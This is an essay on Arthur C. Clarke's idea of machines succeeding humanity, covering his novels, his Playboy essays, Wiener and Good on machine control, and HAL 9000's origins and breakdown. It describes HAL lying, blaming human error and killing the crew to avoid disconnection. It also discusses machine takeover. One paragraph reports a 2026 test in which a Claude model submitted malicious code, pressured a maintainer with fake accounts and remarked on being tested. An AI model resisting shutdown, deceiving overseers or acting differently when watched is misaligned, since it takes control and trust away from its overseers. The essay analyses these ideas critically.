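# Arthur C. Clarke on machines as humanity's successors, and HAL 9000

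## Clarke's life and his stories of humanity as a passing stage

Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) was a British science fiction writer, a populariser of science and a forecaster of technology. In essays and interviews he argued that thinking machines would replace humanity as the leading intelligence on Earth, and that people had no reason to dread this. He called such a machine a "successor". He and the film director Stanley Kubrick created HAL 9000, the spaceship computer that kills most of the crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

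The British mathematician I. J. Good, writing in the 1960s, defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses every human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities. He argued that such a machine could design a better one, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and to leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, quotes this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. A second term from the debate about artificial intelligence, *alignment*, refers to the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Clarke wrote most of the stories below before either term existed.

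### From radar to Kubrick

Clarke came from a farming family in Minehead, on the Somerset coast, and as a boy he liked stargazing and American science fiction magazines, according to the Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*. He moved to London in 1936 and joined the British Interplanetary Society, a group devoted to spaceflight, and later became its president. From 1941 to 1946 he served in the Royal Air Force as a radar instructor and technician. He was the officer in charge of the first radar talk-down equipment during its trials. Ground controllers used it to track an aircraft and guide the pilot to a safe landing in bad weather.

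In 1945 Clarke published a paper on communications satellites in the magazine *Wireless World*. A satellite above the equator that circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn once appears motionless in the sky, so an antenna on the ground can stay pointed at it without moving. Others had described this orbit in 1928, but Clarke was the first to suggest using it for worldwide radio relays. He pictured the relays as large, crewed space stations, since he was writing before the computer era. In 1948 he earned a first-class degree in physics and mathematics at King's College London.

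The popular science book *The Exploration of Space* (1951) and the novel *Childhood's End* (1953) let Clarke write full-time, according to the encyclopedia entry *Clarke, Arthur C. 1917–*. He moved to Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in 1956, largely for the diving. *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book of essays on what technology might bring, established him as a futurist. In 1964 he began work with Kubrick on a science fiction film.

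### Who comes after people, and who looks after them

Clarke seldom wrote about humanity colonising the stars and ruling a galactic empire, as many science fiction writers have. In the chapter *Human Destinies* of *Arthur C. Clarke* (2018), a survey of all Clarke's fiction, the scholar Gary Westfahl finds that Clarke repeatedly anticipated limits on human development. In Clarke's futures, humanity tends to die out through climate change or competition from a new species, or to sink into a long decadence. If it escapes both, it may evolve into a species quite unlike present-day people.

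That sorting is useful, but it doesn't show how large a part machines play in replacing humanity, which varies a good deal from story to story.

"The Lion of Comarre" first appeared in the August 1949 issue of *Thrilling Wonder Stories*, according to its BookBrainz entry. Comarre is a hidden city run by machines, which feed its sleeping inhabitants dreams made to suit their wishes. A restless young man finds his way in, shakes off the dream prepared for him, and discovers that the sleepers do not want to be rescued. The story also has self-aware robots. A Spanish edition pairs it with Clarke's short novel *Against the Fall of Night* and includes an introduction by Clarke. According to the cover text, both works have a hero at odds with the world around him.

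The machines in Comarre do what their builders designed them to do and give the sleepers what they want. They conquer no one, and by the definition above they are fairly well aligned. Clarke still portrays the city as a dead end, and he objects to what people become when machines serve them too well.

In *Childhood's End* humanity's successors are its own children, and machines play little part. Alien ships station themselves above the world's great cities, and their crews, the Overlords, supervise the Earth for about a century. They insist on equal treatment for everyone, outlaw cruelty to animals, and end hunger and war. *Childhood's End: Human Nature and Utopia*, an essay on a New York University website, focuses on what people lose in exchange. Original science withers because it seems futile to spend a lifetime on secrets that the Overlords probably uncovered long ago. Creative art almost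 stops once conflict has gone. When a visibly superior mind takes charge, people lose heart for work that it could do better. The Overlords are flesh and blood, but an ultraintelligent machine in their place would have the same effect.

The Overlords turn out to serve the Overmind, a vast group intelligence without a body. A generation of human children changes, merges into a single mind and joins the Overmind. Jan, the last man alive, stays behind and describes the Earth's disintegration to the departing Overlords, and *Homo sapiens* becomes extinct. Despite their science, the Overlords cannot follow the children, and Clarke calls their position an evolutionary cul-de-sac. The novel therefore fits awkwardly with any theory in which the cleverest party inherits the future, since the Overlords outthink humanity throughout.

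There are two reasons for caution in reading the book as a statement of Clarke's beliefs. One is the disclaimer he printed at the front of the first edition: "The opinions expressed in this book are not those of the author." The New York University essay connects this to the novel's refrain that the stars are not for mankind, which contradicted what Clarke campaigned for. The other is the essay's objection to the biology. Evolution has no direction or goal, so a ladder with savages near the bottom and an Overmind at the top is a storyteller's device. The objection is correct, and it also applies to much of Clarke's language elsewhere, but it has less force where a species redesigns itself on purpose, because engineers have goals.

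Machines return in *The City and the Stars* (1956), which Clarke reworked from *Against the Fall of Night*, published in *Startling Stories* in November 1948. The novel is set more than a billion years from now in Diaspar, a desert city whose people believe they are the only human beings left. According to Moylan's *Ideological Contradiction in Clarke's The City and the Stars* (1977), the city's Central Computer stores the genetic code and memories of every citizen. It gives a stored citizen a new and perfect body, the citizen lives for a thousand years, and the pattern then goes back into the computer until the citizen's next life.

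The designers foresaw that such a city might stagnate, so they added Jesters, who stir up small crises to keep life interesting, and Uniques, whom the computer creates with no earlier life to tie them to the place. The hero, Alvin, is a Unique. Gaydosik notes in *The City and the Stars by Arthur C. Clarke* (2019) that there have been only fifteen Uniques in a billion years. Nearly everyone else is too frightened even to look over the walls.

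In the earlier version, Alvin tells the city's ageing rulers that the machines are the real rulers of Diaspar and that its people have become cowards, according to EBSCO's *Against the Fall of Night by Arthur C. Clarke*. Diaspar resembles Comarre on a larger scale, except that the Central Computer helps Alvin open the city to the outside world by helping him gain control of the robot that leads him to a starship. Its designers had wanted someone to do that eventually, and the machine has carried out their intention for a billion years, long after everyone in Diaspar forgot it.

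Alvin finds a second surviving society, Lys, where people live in villages, read one another's minds and accept natural death. With Hilvar, a friend from Lys, he flies to the centre of the galaxy and learns that the alien Invaders, whom legend blames for humanity's retreat to Earth, never existed. The real cause was the Mad Mind. Scientists of the old galactic empire had built it as a mind free of any body, but it was insane and hostile to matter. It destroyed half the civilised worlds before the empire shut it inside an artificial star, the Black Sun.

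The empire then built another mind of the same kind, Vanamonde, which matured more slowly and was not mad. Readers of the current AI debate may recognise this approach. The Black Sun will one day fail, and Vanamonde is then supposed to fight the Mad Mind. Most of the empire's people left the galaxy.

The Mad Mind is literally an artificial intelligence, in that people made it and it thinks. It already appears in the 1948 story, which makes it Clarke's earliest large-scale case of failed alignment. It is weak evidence about real machines, though. Clarke needed a catastrophe big enough to empty a galaxy, and he gives the Mad Mind no hardware or program and never explains what went wrong when it was made.

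Moylan, writing as a Marxist critic, reads the Mad Mind in two ways. In the first reading, it stands for capitalism's failure to control its own science, which fits the plot closely enough. In the second, it shows a fear of reason itself, because a mind that rebels against the empire has to be called "mad". Vanamonde is a problem for the second reading, because Clarke presents this equally free and bodiless mind as gentle. Moylan answers that Vanamonde is the empire's soldier, but the empire left long ago and nobody is giving Vanamonde orders.

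The critics also emphasize different parts of the ending. Gaydosik closes with the people of Diaspar and Lys rebuilding the Earth and exploring the galaxy again. Moylan expects the race that Vanamonde represents to surpass them. *Human Destinies* includes both their recovered ambitions and their eventual demise. That seems the fairest account, since the book's heroes get their future back while much greater minds wait for the last battle.

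"The Nine Billion Names of God", which Clarke collected in *The Other Side of the Sky* (1958), gives a computer a much smaller part. Tibetan monks hire one to print every possible name of God. They believe this task is the purpose of the human race, and it would have taken them thousands of years by hand. The machine finishes the list in about a hundred days, and as the two engineers who tended it ride away, the stars begin to go out.

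### Flesh, machine, energy

Clarke set out the whole succession most explicitly in the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, published in July 1968, shortly after the film's release. In his author's note to *2010*, he explains that he wrote the novel between 1964 and 1968, while the film was in production, and that each version influenced the other. He sometimes revised the manuscript after watching footage that Kubrick had shot from an earlier draft. The Clarke Foundation calls the book a novelization of the film, which understates the novel's part in shaping the film.

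Late in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, when the astronaut David Bowman is in orbit around Saturn's moon Japetus and about to meet the work of an alien civilisation, Clarke breaks off to tell that civilisation's history. Its first explorers were flesh and blood, and felt awe, wonder and loneliness. They found nothing in the galaxy more precious than mind, so they encouraged it wherever it showed signs of appearing. "And sometimes, dispassionately, they had to weed." They reached the Earth long after the dinosaurs had died out, altered many of its species, and left machines behind to finish the job. Then they moved on, knowing that they could not judge the results for at least a million years.

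Then, having reached the limits of flesh and blood, they moved into machines as soon as their machines were better than their bodies. Clarke describes two stages. They first transferred their brains into bodies of metal and plastic, so a living organ still did the thinking. Later they transferred their thoughts alone, without the brain. At this point they no longer needed vehicles: "They no longer built spaceships. They were spaceships."

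The aliens' machine age "swiftly passed". They learned to store their knowledge in "the structure of space itself" and to preserve their minds for ever in "frozen lattices of light". They no longer needed metal bodies, so they turned themselves into pure energy. The machine bodies they abandoned on a thousand worlds twitched for a while and then rusted away. The aliens could now go anywhere in the galaxy, beyond the reach of time, and they still watched over the experiments their ancestors had begun.

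The steps are not equally credible. Moving a brain into an artificial body is a very hard engineering problem. Moving the thoughts alone assumes that a mind is a pattern that another material can carry, the same assumption that lets Diaspar keep its citizens in a computer. Philosophers and scientists are divided on that assumption. Clarke offers no mechanism for the last step, which relies on "the structure of space itself", a phrase with no basis in known physics.

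These aliens become their own successors rather than being overtaken by a separate race of machines. The same people, or at any rate the same line of minds, go through every stage, and Clarke remarks that they had not wholly forgotten their origin in the slime of a vanished sea. The separate machines they built have remained servants. The great slab on Japetus is not alive and has no emotions. It has waited three million years, and when Bowman descends towards it, its logic circuits decide what to do according to its original orders.

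Elsewhere in the novel Clarke applies the sequence to humanity, in a passage quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Inching Closer to Clarke's Prediction*. In it, artificial body parts keep improving until people give up flesh altogether. Eventually the brain might go too, since electronic intelligence, of which HAL is the book's example, had proved that consciousness does not depend on it. A few "mystically inclined biologists" suppose that even the robot body is only a stepping-stone to what people once called spirit. Clarke reports the aliens' history as fact but presents the human version as scientists' speculation, which he treats with some humor. In the end Bowman skips the machine stage, and the aliens turn him directly into the Star-Child, an immortal being at home in open space.

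Clarke remained attached to the idea. Almost thirty years later, in *3001: The Final Odyssey* (1997), he retold the aliens' history in nearly the same words, though their shining new homes were now made of metal and gemstone instead of metal and plastic.

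## The essays that call the machine our successor

Clarke's aliens are fictional, but he made much the same forecast about humanity in his own voice, in two essays for *Playboy*. The magazine printed the first in July 1961 as "Machina ex Deux", according to an online page of extracts from Clarke's *Profiles Of The Future*. A year later it became "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of that book. Clarke revised the book more than once, and the easiest text to find today is a late one. *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) reproduces long extracts from the 1999 edition and notes many of its differences from the 1962 edition.

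Clarke called the idea that machines will succeed humanity a tired old cliché and traced it back through Karel Čapek's robots, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* to the Greek myth of Daedalus. His own contribution was an argument, which has six steps in the 1999 text.

1. Tools made their first users obsolete. About a million years ago, ape-men began to pick up sticks and stones. A tool user does better with an upright stance and skilful hands, and has no need of large canine teeth. Tools therefore favoured the changes that produced *Homo sapiens*, and the ape-men died out. In Clarke's phrase, "tools invented man".

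2. Technological evolution has taken over from biological evolution, and it is far more rapid. The ape-men's tools caused them to evolve into their successor. This time, Clarke writes, "The tool we have invented is our successor."

3. Brains are poor engineering. A brain packs about ten billion neurons, which Clarke treats as switches, into a tenth of a cubic foot. Engineers could fit 100,000 components into a whole cubic foot in the 1950s, about a million in the 1960s and some hundred million by the 1970s. The brain was still a thousand times denser, but neurons are slow and bulky, and the mathematician John von Neumann had calculated that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient. Clarke concludes that a computer equal to a brain need be no bigger than a matchbox. He is just as rude about the eye, a camera made of water and jelly. Anyone who stares at the middle letter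 of the word "PHOTOGRAPHY" will find that the ends of the word blur.

4. Space favours machines. If the known universe shrank to the size of the Earth, the part where people can live without spacesuits would be about as big as an atom. Machines can stand extremes of heat, pressure and gravity, and they can wait out a voyage of centuries.

5. People may merge with machines for a time. Clarke credits this idea to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who suggested in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) that mechanical parts might one day replace everything except the brain. Clarke looks forward to a human consciousness that can move from machine to machine and become a submarine, a spaceship or a television network.

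6. The organic part then becomes a hindrance, and the partnership discards it. Clarke thinks this must happen, and that people have "nothing to regret, and certainly nothing to fear".

Clarke had some hindsight in the 1999 edition, which adds the microchip and Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov. In the 1962 edition, according to Arsov's notes, a computer as complex as the brain took up a single floor of the Empire State Building. Clarke was answering a neurophysiologist who had said in the 1950s that such a computer would be as large as the whole building and would need Niagara Falls to cool it. His boldest claim, the matchbox, is in both editions.

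Clarke's comparison with the ape-men is weaker than he makes it sound. The ape-men were succeeded by their own descendants, but machines would not be descended from us. The example shows that tools can reshape the species that uses them, but not that they can replace it. His example of the eye concerns the senses and has little to do with thought. Each neuron has thousands of connections and does more than a switch, and counting the parts doesn't help an engineer wire them together. Clarke grants that living things have one great advantage, the ability to develop from simple to complex unaided, and he suspects that intelligence can begin only in this way. His argument from space holds up best, because probes had already gone where no crew could. Although it explains why machines would inherit the galaxy, it doesn't explain why they would take over the Earth.

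Michael Crichton, who later wrote and directed *Westworld*, a film about murderous theme-park robots, reviewed Clarke's book for Harvard's student newspaper in 1963 without mentioning its chapter on machines. In the review, *The Shape of the Future*, he praises the pages on spaceflight, lists "artificial life" among Clarke's forecasts, and doubts that New Yorkers will stay up until three in the morning to watch the Tokyo Olympics live.

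### Wiener on speed, and Samuel's reply

Many of Clarke's contemporaries reassured themselves that a computer only follows instructions, so a person with enough time and patience could do anything it does. Clarke replied by quoting Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, accepts that people may eventually be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour. But if the machine works much faster than its makers can think, they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished, when criticism is useless. To prevent a disaster, people need both a way to stop the machine and the knowledge that it needs stopping, which they may not get in time. Wiener compares this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot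 stand because he no longer senses the position of his body.

Clarke concluded that "even machines less intelligent than us might escape from our control" through speed alone (the wording is from 1999). This point is stronger than most of his chapter because it doesn't depend on a forecast about matchbox-sized brains. His source, Wiener, wrote that machines can transcend some of their designers' limitations and that in doing so they "may be both effective and dangerous". Oddly, Clarke's quotation in the 1999 text omits the warning in the second half of that sentence.

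Wiener's best evidence was a checkers program that learned from its games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel disagreed with Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

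Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't require one. Wiener imagines an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. The factory carries out only the owner's intentions and the subsidiary ones that follow from them, just as Samuel describes.

Two decades later Samuel had not changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a set of comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) calls Wiener's late concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". He also points out that Wiener had been much calmer in 1952, when Wiener thought the machine's only dangers were those of human stupidity. Samuel's verdict is fair enough for the computers of 1981, but few of them did anything important for long without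 a person checking the results, so they were hardly a test of what Wiener feared.

### The chain reaction and the optimum population

Clarke returned to the subject in *The Mind of the Machine*, which *Playboy* printed in December 1968. This time he offered a mechanism, which he calls a chain reaction and which is Good's intelligence explosion with a rough timetable. Clarke supposes that a computer generation may last only a few months by the time machines become intelligent, so the ultraintelligent machine should follow in "a very few generations". The timetable depends on his undefended assumption that each improvement leaves the next one no harder to find. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get cleverer, the reaction slows down.

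Clarke expects machines to eventually do nearly all paid work. He then asks, as unemotionally as he says he can, what the optimum human population would be in an automated world run by machines, and notes that one possible answer is zero. His own estimate starts from a remark by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who saw no point in a world with more people than one could get to know in a lifetime. Clarke puts that number at 10,000 to 100,000, allows generously for duplication, wastage and special talents, and arrives at a million, at a time when more than three billion people were alive.

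Clarke adds that the human population can change quickly. With real effort, and perhaps some help from biologists, it could reach a trillion in four generations, though each generation would have to be more than four times as large as the last. Shrinking the population would be harder for psychological reasons, but possible. If the machines decided that more than a million people amounted to an epidemic, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150. Clarke hopes such drastic measures will not be necessary.

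Clarke was joking, more or less, but at least one reader remembered the joke for over thirty years. In *A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke*, Fehlinger (2001) told a mailing list that he had wondered very much whether he would make the cut himself. His discomfort seems reasonable, because Clarke asks how many people the world has a "requirement" for, as if each person had to be useful to somebody to count. The joke also depends on the machines already having the power to give the order.

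Elsewhere in the essay Clarke is more soothing. He pictures a small, nomadic human race on a planet that has largely returned to wilderness, with the machines' own culture somewhere in the deep sea or in orbit. He expects the two societies to have constant but light contact, and writes that "there will be no areas of conflict". He sees no reason the arrangement could not last for many centuries. His model is the Amish of Pennsylvania, who have rejected much of modern America's technology and values but still prosper within the country.

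Clarke describes the analogy as remote. The Amish prosper partly because the society around them lets them. They are citizens, its laws protect their farms, and they can argue with its officials in a shared language. Clarke expects the machines to develop goals "wholly incomprehensible to us", and he doesn't name anything that would oblige them to leave people their wilderness.

In the long run, Clarke says, the machines may leave for the stars, leaving people once again the reluctant masters of the solar system. He introduces another possibility with a very short story by Fredric Brown, in which someone asks a supercomputer whether there is a God. The computer first makes sure that people no longer control its power supply, then replies, "Now there is." Clarke reads the story optimistically despite the computer's precaution. He calls it an echo from the future and suggests that perhaps humanity's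 role is "not to worship God—but to create him", after which our work will be over and we can play.

### The condition that Clarke left out

The essay's optimism relies on I. J. Good, whom Clarke quotes as saying, "The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need make." In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good had made this claim on the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

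Clarke may not have cut the condition himself, since Good repeats the claim without it in another sentence that Vinge quotes from the same paper. But Good had taken the condition seriously for years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) says that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing will be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

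In his full sentence, Good wrote that people can stop inventing if the machine is docile, and that condition changes the argument substantially. Clarke reasons that machines more intelligent than people *can* answer all our questions and solve all our problems, then writes as though they will. He builds his next paragraph on the word "need", and most of what follows is about how people will spend their free time. He leaves out the question of why the machine would work for them.

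Clarke does see danger. He also quotes Good's remark that building such a machine means playing with fire, which once helped people keep the other animals at bay, and answers that this time we may be the other animals. He quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT, who doubted whether people could keep control of superior machines, "assuming that we would want to", a phrase Clarke finds ominous. But he proposes no way of keeping control, so his peaceful future depends on the machines being friendly of their own accord, and his only argument that they would be is in the earlier essay.

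### Does intelligence bring cooperation?

Clarke writes in "The Obsolescence of Man" that "the higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness." (This too is the 1999 text, and Arsov notes no difference from 1962.) He considers the hostile machine of popular fiction too absurd to be worth refuting. He says people who believe in it are projecting their own aggressive instincts, inherited from the jungle, which a machine would not have. He implies that humans would start any war between men and machines.

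The point about instincts is a good one, since nobody has to build anger or a lust for territory into a computer. But a machine that isn't hostile won't necessarily cooperate, and intelligence doesn't guarantee good will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding the means to an end, and that skill does not determine the end. Wiener's bottle factory has no malice toward its owner, and a more intelligent factory would only fill the warehouse sooner. In Wiener's grimmer case, a machine that learns to fight from a war game may win on points but lose the country, if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants.

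Some criticisms of the thesis support Clarke's view. Some philosophers hold that reasoning can discover moral truths and that anyone who fully grasps such a truth will be moved to act on it, so a superhuman reasoner would also be superhumanly good. The usual reply is that a machine might know what morality requires and not care. Other critics accept the thesis as a claim about possible minds but think it says little about the machines people will build, because engineers do not pick goals at random and a machine that learns from human writing picks up human concerns. That seems right to me, but it makes cooperativeness depend on how people build and train the machine, whereas Clarke said it came with intelligence.

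Clever agents see the advantages of working together when the other party has something to offer. Clarke could also have made this argument, but he forecast that people will have less and less to offer.

The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports that during a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replays the model frequently attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that doing so would harm real people. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute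 and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

Clarke's own examples also weaken his case. He likens modern people to the Neanderthals, who met a cleverer species and died out. He writes that intelligence develops through "struggle and conflict", but a few pages later he says that intelligent machines will have no taste for either. Wiener draws the opposite lesson from history. He observes that slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience. He reasons that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up running their Roman masters' affairs.

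### The prediction and the consolation

Clarke predicts that machines will surpass people and take over from them, and he thinks people should not mind. He does not separate the prediction from the judgment, but a reader can accept either one and reject the other.

The sceptics of the 1960s rejected the prediction by denying that machines could think, an objection that looks much weaker now. In 1968 Clarke forecast that a computer would become world chess champion and that die-hards would then say chess involves no real thinking. Computers have since won at chess, and they now do expert work in fields far harder to automate. Clarke admitted in his 1999 postscript that a machine with HAL's abilities was proving much more difficult to build than the enthusiasts had imagined, but that difficulty affects only the timing of the prediction.

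A better objection is that machines could surpass people in ability without succeeding them, because succession is a matter of power, and people have some say in how much power they hand over. Unlike the ape-men, who could not see where their sharp stones were leading, people can foresee at least some of what lies ahead, so they can refuse to build certain machines and insist on supervising others. Clarke half admits this in 1968, when he urges his readers to think about the future "while we still have some control over the rules". His best answer would be Wiener's argument that people who rely on machines too fast to supervise may lose control without ever deciding to give it up. That argument makes a takeover a serious possibility, but it does not support Clarke's view that a takeover is the next stage of evolution.

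Clarke offers very little support for the value judgement. He says that no individual lives for ever and asks why the species should. But people do not conclude from their own mortality that an early death is no loss. He also borrows Nietzsche's image of man as a rope stretched between the animal and the superhuman, and considers that a noble purpose to have served. He concedes that the old fears of technology are justified from "the self-centred, human point of view", but says this will soon no longer be the most important one.

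That reply assumes that the successor will have a point of view worth giving way to. Component densities and the hazards of space are not evidence that it will feel anything, or want anything that matters. The aliens in *2001* kept whatever they cared about when they moved their own minds into metal, but the machines in the essays might inherit nothing from their makers. If they turned out to be Wiener's bottle factory on a galactic scale, Nietzsche's rope would lead to nothing of value, and people would not be self-centred to object to being replaced.

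## HAL 9000 and Clarke's other machines that escape control

In his essays, Clarke expected intelligent machines to be cooperative, and the first computers he wrote for *2001* were. They looked after the crew, although one was rather fussy about rules. The computer that kills people first appeared about eighteen months into the work.

### From Socrates to HAL

Clarke started on what he called the robot sequence in June 1964, according to his production log, which a film website reprints as *Arthur C. Clarke's '2001: A Space Odyssey' Diary*. He later published the discarded chapter in full in *The Lost Worlds of 2001*. Its robot, Socrates, is a roughly man-sized machine of steel and crystal, with a corkscrew and a beer-can opener on its left arm. Socrates watches over two astronauts, Whitehead and Kaminski, who are hibernating in a test capsule on Earth. The robot's designer, Bruno Forster,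 shows it to some visiting congressmen, and one asks whether the arrangement is safe.

Forster answers by ordering Socrates to switch off the oxygen. The robot hesitates for about a second, then replies, "Order rejected. Law-one violation." Law one is Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Forster is relieved, because he knew that the circuits "weren't foolproof yet". The robot comes out of the scene better than its maker, who had a stop button but still risked the lives of two sleeping men on a demonstration for politicians.

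In August 1964 Kubrick suggested making the computer female and calling her Athena. The name is in the July 1965 screenplay, according to the catalogue entry for *2001 - A Space Odyssey* at University of the Arts London, which holds Kubrick's papers. In this version of the voyage, accidents cause the trouble. In *Arthur C. Clarke, The Lost Worlds of 2001*, the blogger mmcirvin (2023) describes a mechanical failure that makes a small pod crash, knocking the main antenna off the ship, and a crew member who cannot be revived from hibernation. Bowman wants to go after the antenna, but Athena refuses to let him out because a standing order forbids leaving the ship unattended. He has to rewrite her instructions while the antenna drifts further away.

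The fault here is in the order, which is usually sensible but wrong in this case. Athena doesn't resist when Bowman changes it, so the mistake only delays him.

On 15 October 1965, Kubrick decided to kill off the whole crew except Bowman. Clarke wrote in his log that the idea was drastic but right, since Odysseus was also a sole survivor. Typed notes from six days later, catalogued by the University of the Arts London as *The Computer*, have Kubrick's handwritten corrections. Their headings include "The Lie", "Paradoxes and Lies", "Fear of Erasure" and "Murder".

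Mmcirvin suspects that Clarke would not have written the struggle with HAL without Kubrick, and the dates support this. Clarke could imagine hostile machines, though. In May 1964 he suggested that the film's aliens might be machines that regard organic life as "a hideous disease", and Kubrick thought the idea was cute.

Another important change from the first draft was to make the purpose of the mission secret. In that draft everyone knows the purpose, so HAL would have had nothing to lie about. Clarke later doubted that anyone could have kept the secret for as long as the film assumes.

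### The advisers and the name

Marvin Minsky's part was smaller than his reputation suggests. In the 2011 Web of Stories interview *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he recalls that Kubrick first came to him to ask about computer graphics, then decided, correctly in Minsky's view, that animators would do the job better. Kubrick also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected good voices but doubted that the machines would understand much of what they said. He says in *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron* that Kubrick would not tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL and can hardly have shaped its breakdown.

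I. J. Good advised Kubrick on computers too. His influence is clearest in the novel, where Clarke has Minsky and Good show in the 1980s how neural networks could be generated automatically. HAL's brain is grown by such a process rather than programmed line by line, which makes it easier to believe that its builders did not foresee what it would do.

*What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017), a study based on the Kubrick archive, reports that IBM supplied equipment, advice and a design for Athena. Kubrick rejected the design. He wanted a simpler computer room that actors could use in action scenes. In a September 1965 memo, he asked his assistant Roger Caras whether IBM could lend somebody from England to help with dialogue and jargon, and specified that he should not be a "stick-in-the-mud" (BFI, *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'*).

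By August 1966 Kubrick was worried, and he asked Caras whether IBM knew that a main theme of the story was "a psychotic computer". Caras telephoned the company's head of public relations and explained that HAL causes human deaths. IBM did not object, provided that nothing associated its name with the equipment failure. Abrams reports that IBM still had its logos taken off the spaceship's instrument panels and advised its employees not to see the film.

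Each letter of HAL comes one place before the corresponding letter of IBM in the alphabet. In *The Lost Worlds of 2001*, Clarke called the idea that the name was derived from IBM an "annoying and persistent myth". He wrote that HAL stands for Heuristically programmed ALgorithmic computer, and that he and Kubrick would have changed the name if they had noticed the coincidence, because IBM had been so helpful. He put the odds against it at 26 cubed, or 17,576 to 1, and checked the figure on a calculator he called HAL Jr.

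Abrams doesn't believe the denial. He thinks Kubrick was being mischievous and that the name may be an oblique reference to IBM's dealings with Nazi Germany, though he concedes that nobody will ever know. The long odds against a coincidence are poor evidence for his view, because Clarke and Kubrick weren't choosing letters at random. They wanted a name that people could say, and readers looking for a hidden meaning could have tried other companies and other shifts. Kubrick's anxious letter to Caras also makes a deliberate insult less likely.

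### The breakdown

In the film, HAL asks Bowman whether he has noticed anything odd about the mission and its secrecy. Moments later it reports that a unit controlling the ship's antenna will fail within 72 hours. Bowman brings the unit in, but he and Frank Poole, the other astronaut who is awake, find nothing wrong with it. HAL recommends putting it back and waiting for it to fail. A twin computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake, but HAL blames human error.

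Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to talk where HAL cannot hear them. They agree to put the unit back and, if it keeps working, to disconnect HAL's higher functions. HAL reads their lips through the window.

When Poole goes outside the ship, HAL drives Poole's pod into him and kills him. Bowman takes another pod to recover the body but forgets his helmet. While he is away, HAL turns off the life support of three hibernating crew members, then refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman forces his way through an emergency airlock, goes to the computer's memory and pulls out its modules one at a time. HAL pleads with him, says it is afraid, and regresses to a kind of childhood, singing "Daisy Bell", which Clarke had once heard an IBM computer sing. A recorded message then starts to play, and Bowman learns the purpose of the mission.

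Several of these events differ in the novel. Mission Control recommends disconnecting HAL, and the link to Earth goes dead mid-message. After Poole's death, Bowman begins to wake the hibernating crew, and HAL opens the airlocks and empties the ship of air. Bowman survives by reaching an emergency shelter with its own oxygen.

### Why HAL kills

The film gives parts of an explanation for HAL's actions, but nobody in it puts them together. HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. HAL has also seen the astronauts planning to disconnect it, and the recorded message reveals that HAL was the only one awake on board who knew the secret.

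Kubrick drafted a scene in which an "Other HAL" speaks to Bowman in the computer's brain room and explains what has gone wrong. University of the Arts London's catalogue, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, dates the draft from October 1965 to February 1966, and a page of it survives in Archives Hub's *Two HALs*. HAL says it is very enthusiastic about the mission, but the second voice, which introduces itself as HAL's friend, advises Bowman to ignore this because HAL has become "dangerously unreliable". Kubrick dropped the scene and later the narration. He told *Playboy* in 1968 that he did not want to "spell out a verbal road map", so the film's lack of an explanation is deliberate.

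Kubrick was more forthcoming a year later, in an interview with Joseph Gelmis quoted in The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?* He said that HAL had an acute emotional crisis because it "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". This fits HAL's behavior, since it boasts of a perfect record and blames human error when it is wrong. In the "Other HAL" screenplay Kubrick calls HAL a conscious being that can feel pain and pleasure, so he meant the emotional crisis literally. But the crisis begins after HAL has been wrong about the antenna, and Kubrick doesn't say why it was wrong.

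Clarke's 1968 novel explains why HAL breaks down. According to the study guide LitCharts, HAL has had to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole since the voyage began, and the conflict between truth and concealment wears it down until it makes mistakes. Mission Control monitors HAL's performance over the link with Earth, which has come to feel to HAL like a bad conscience, so the trouble starts with the antenna. HAL might still have coped, but it is threatened with disconnection, which it believes would be death, so it defends itself and plans to continue the mission alone.

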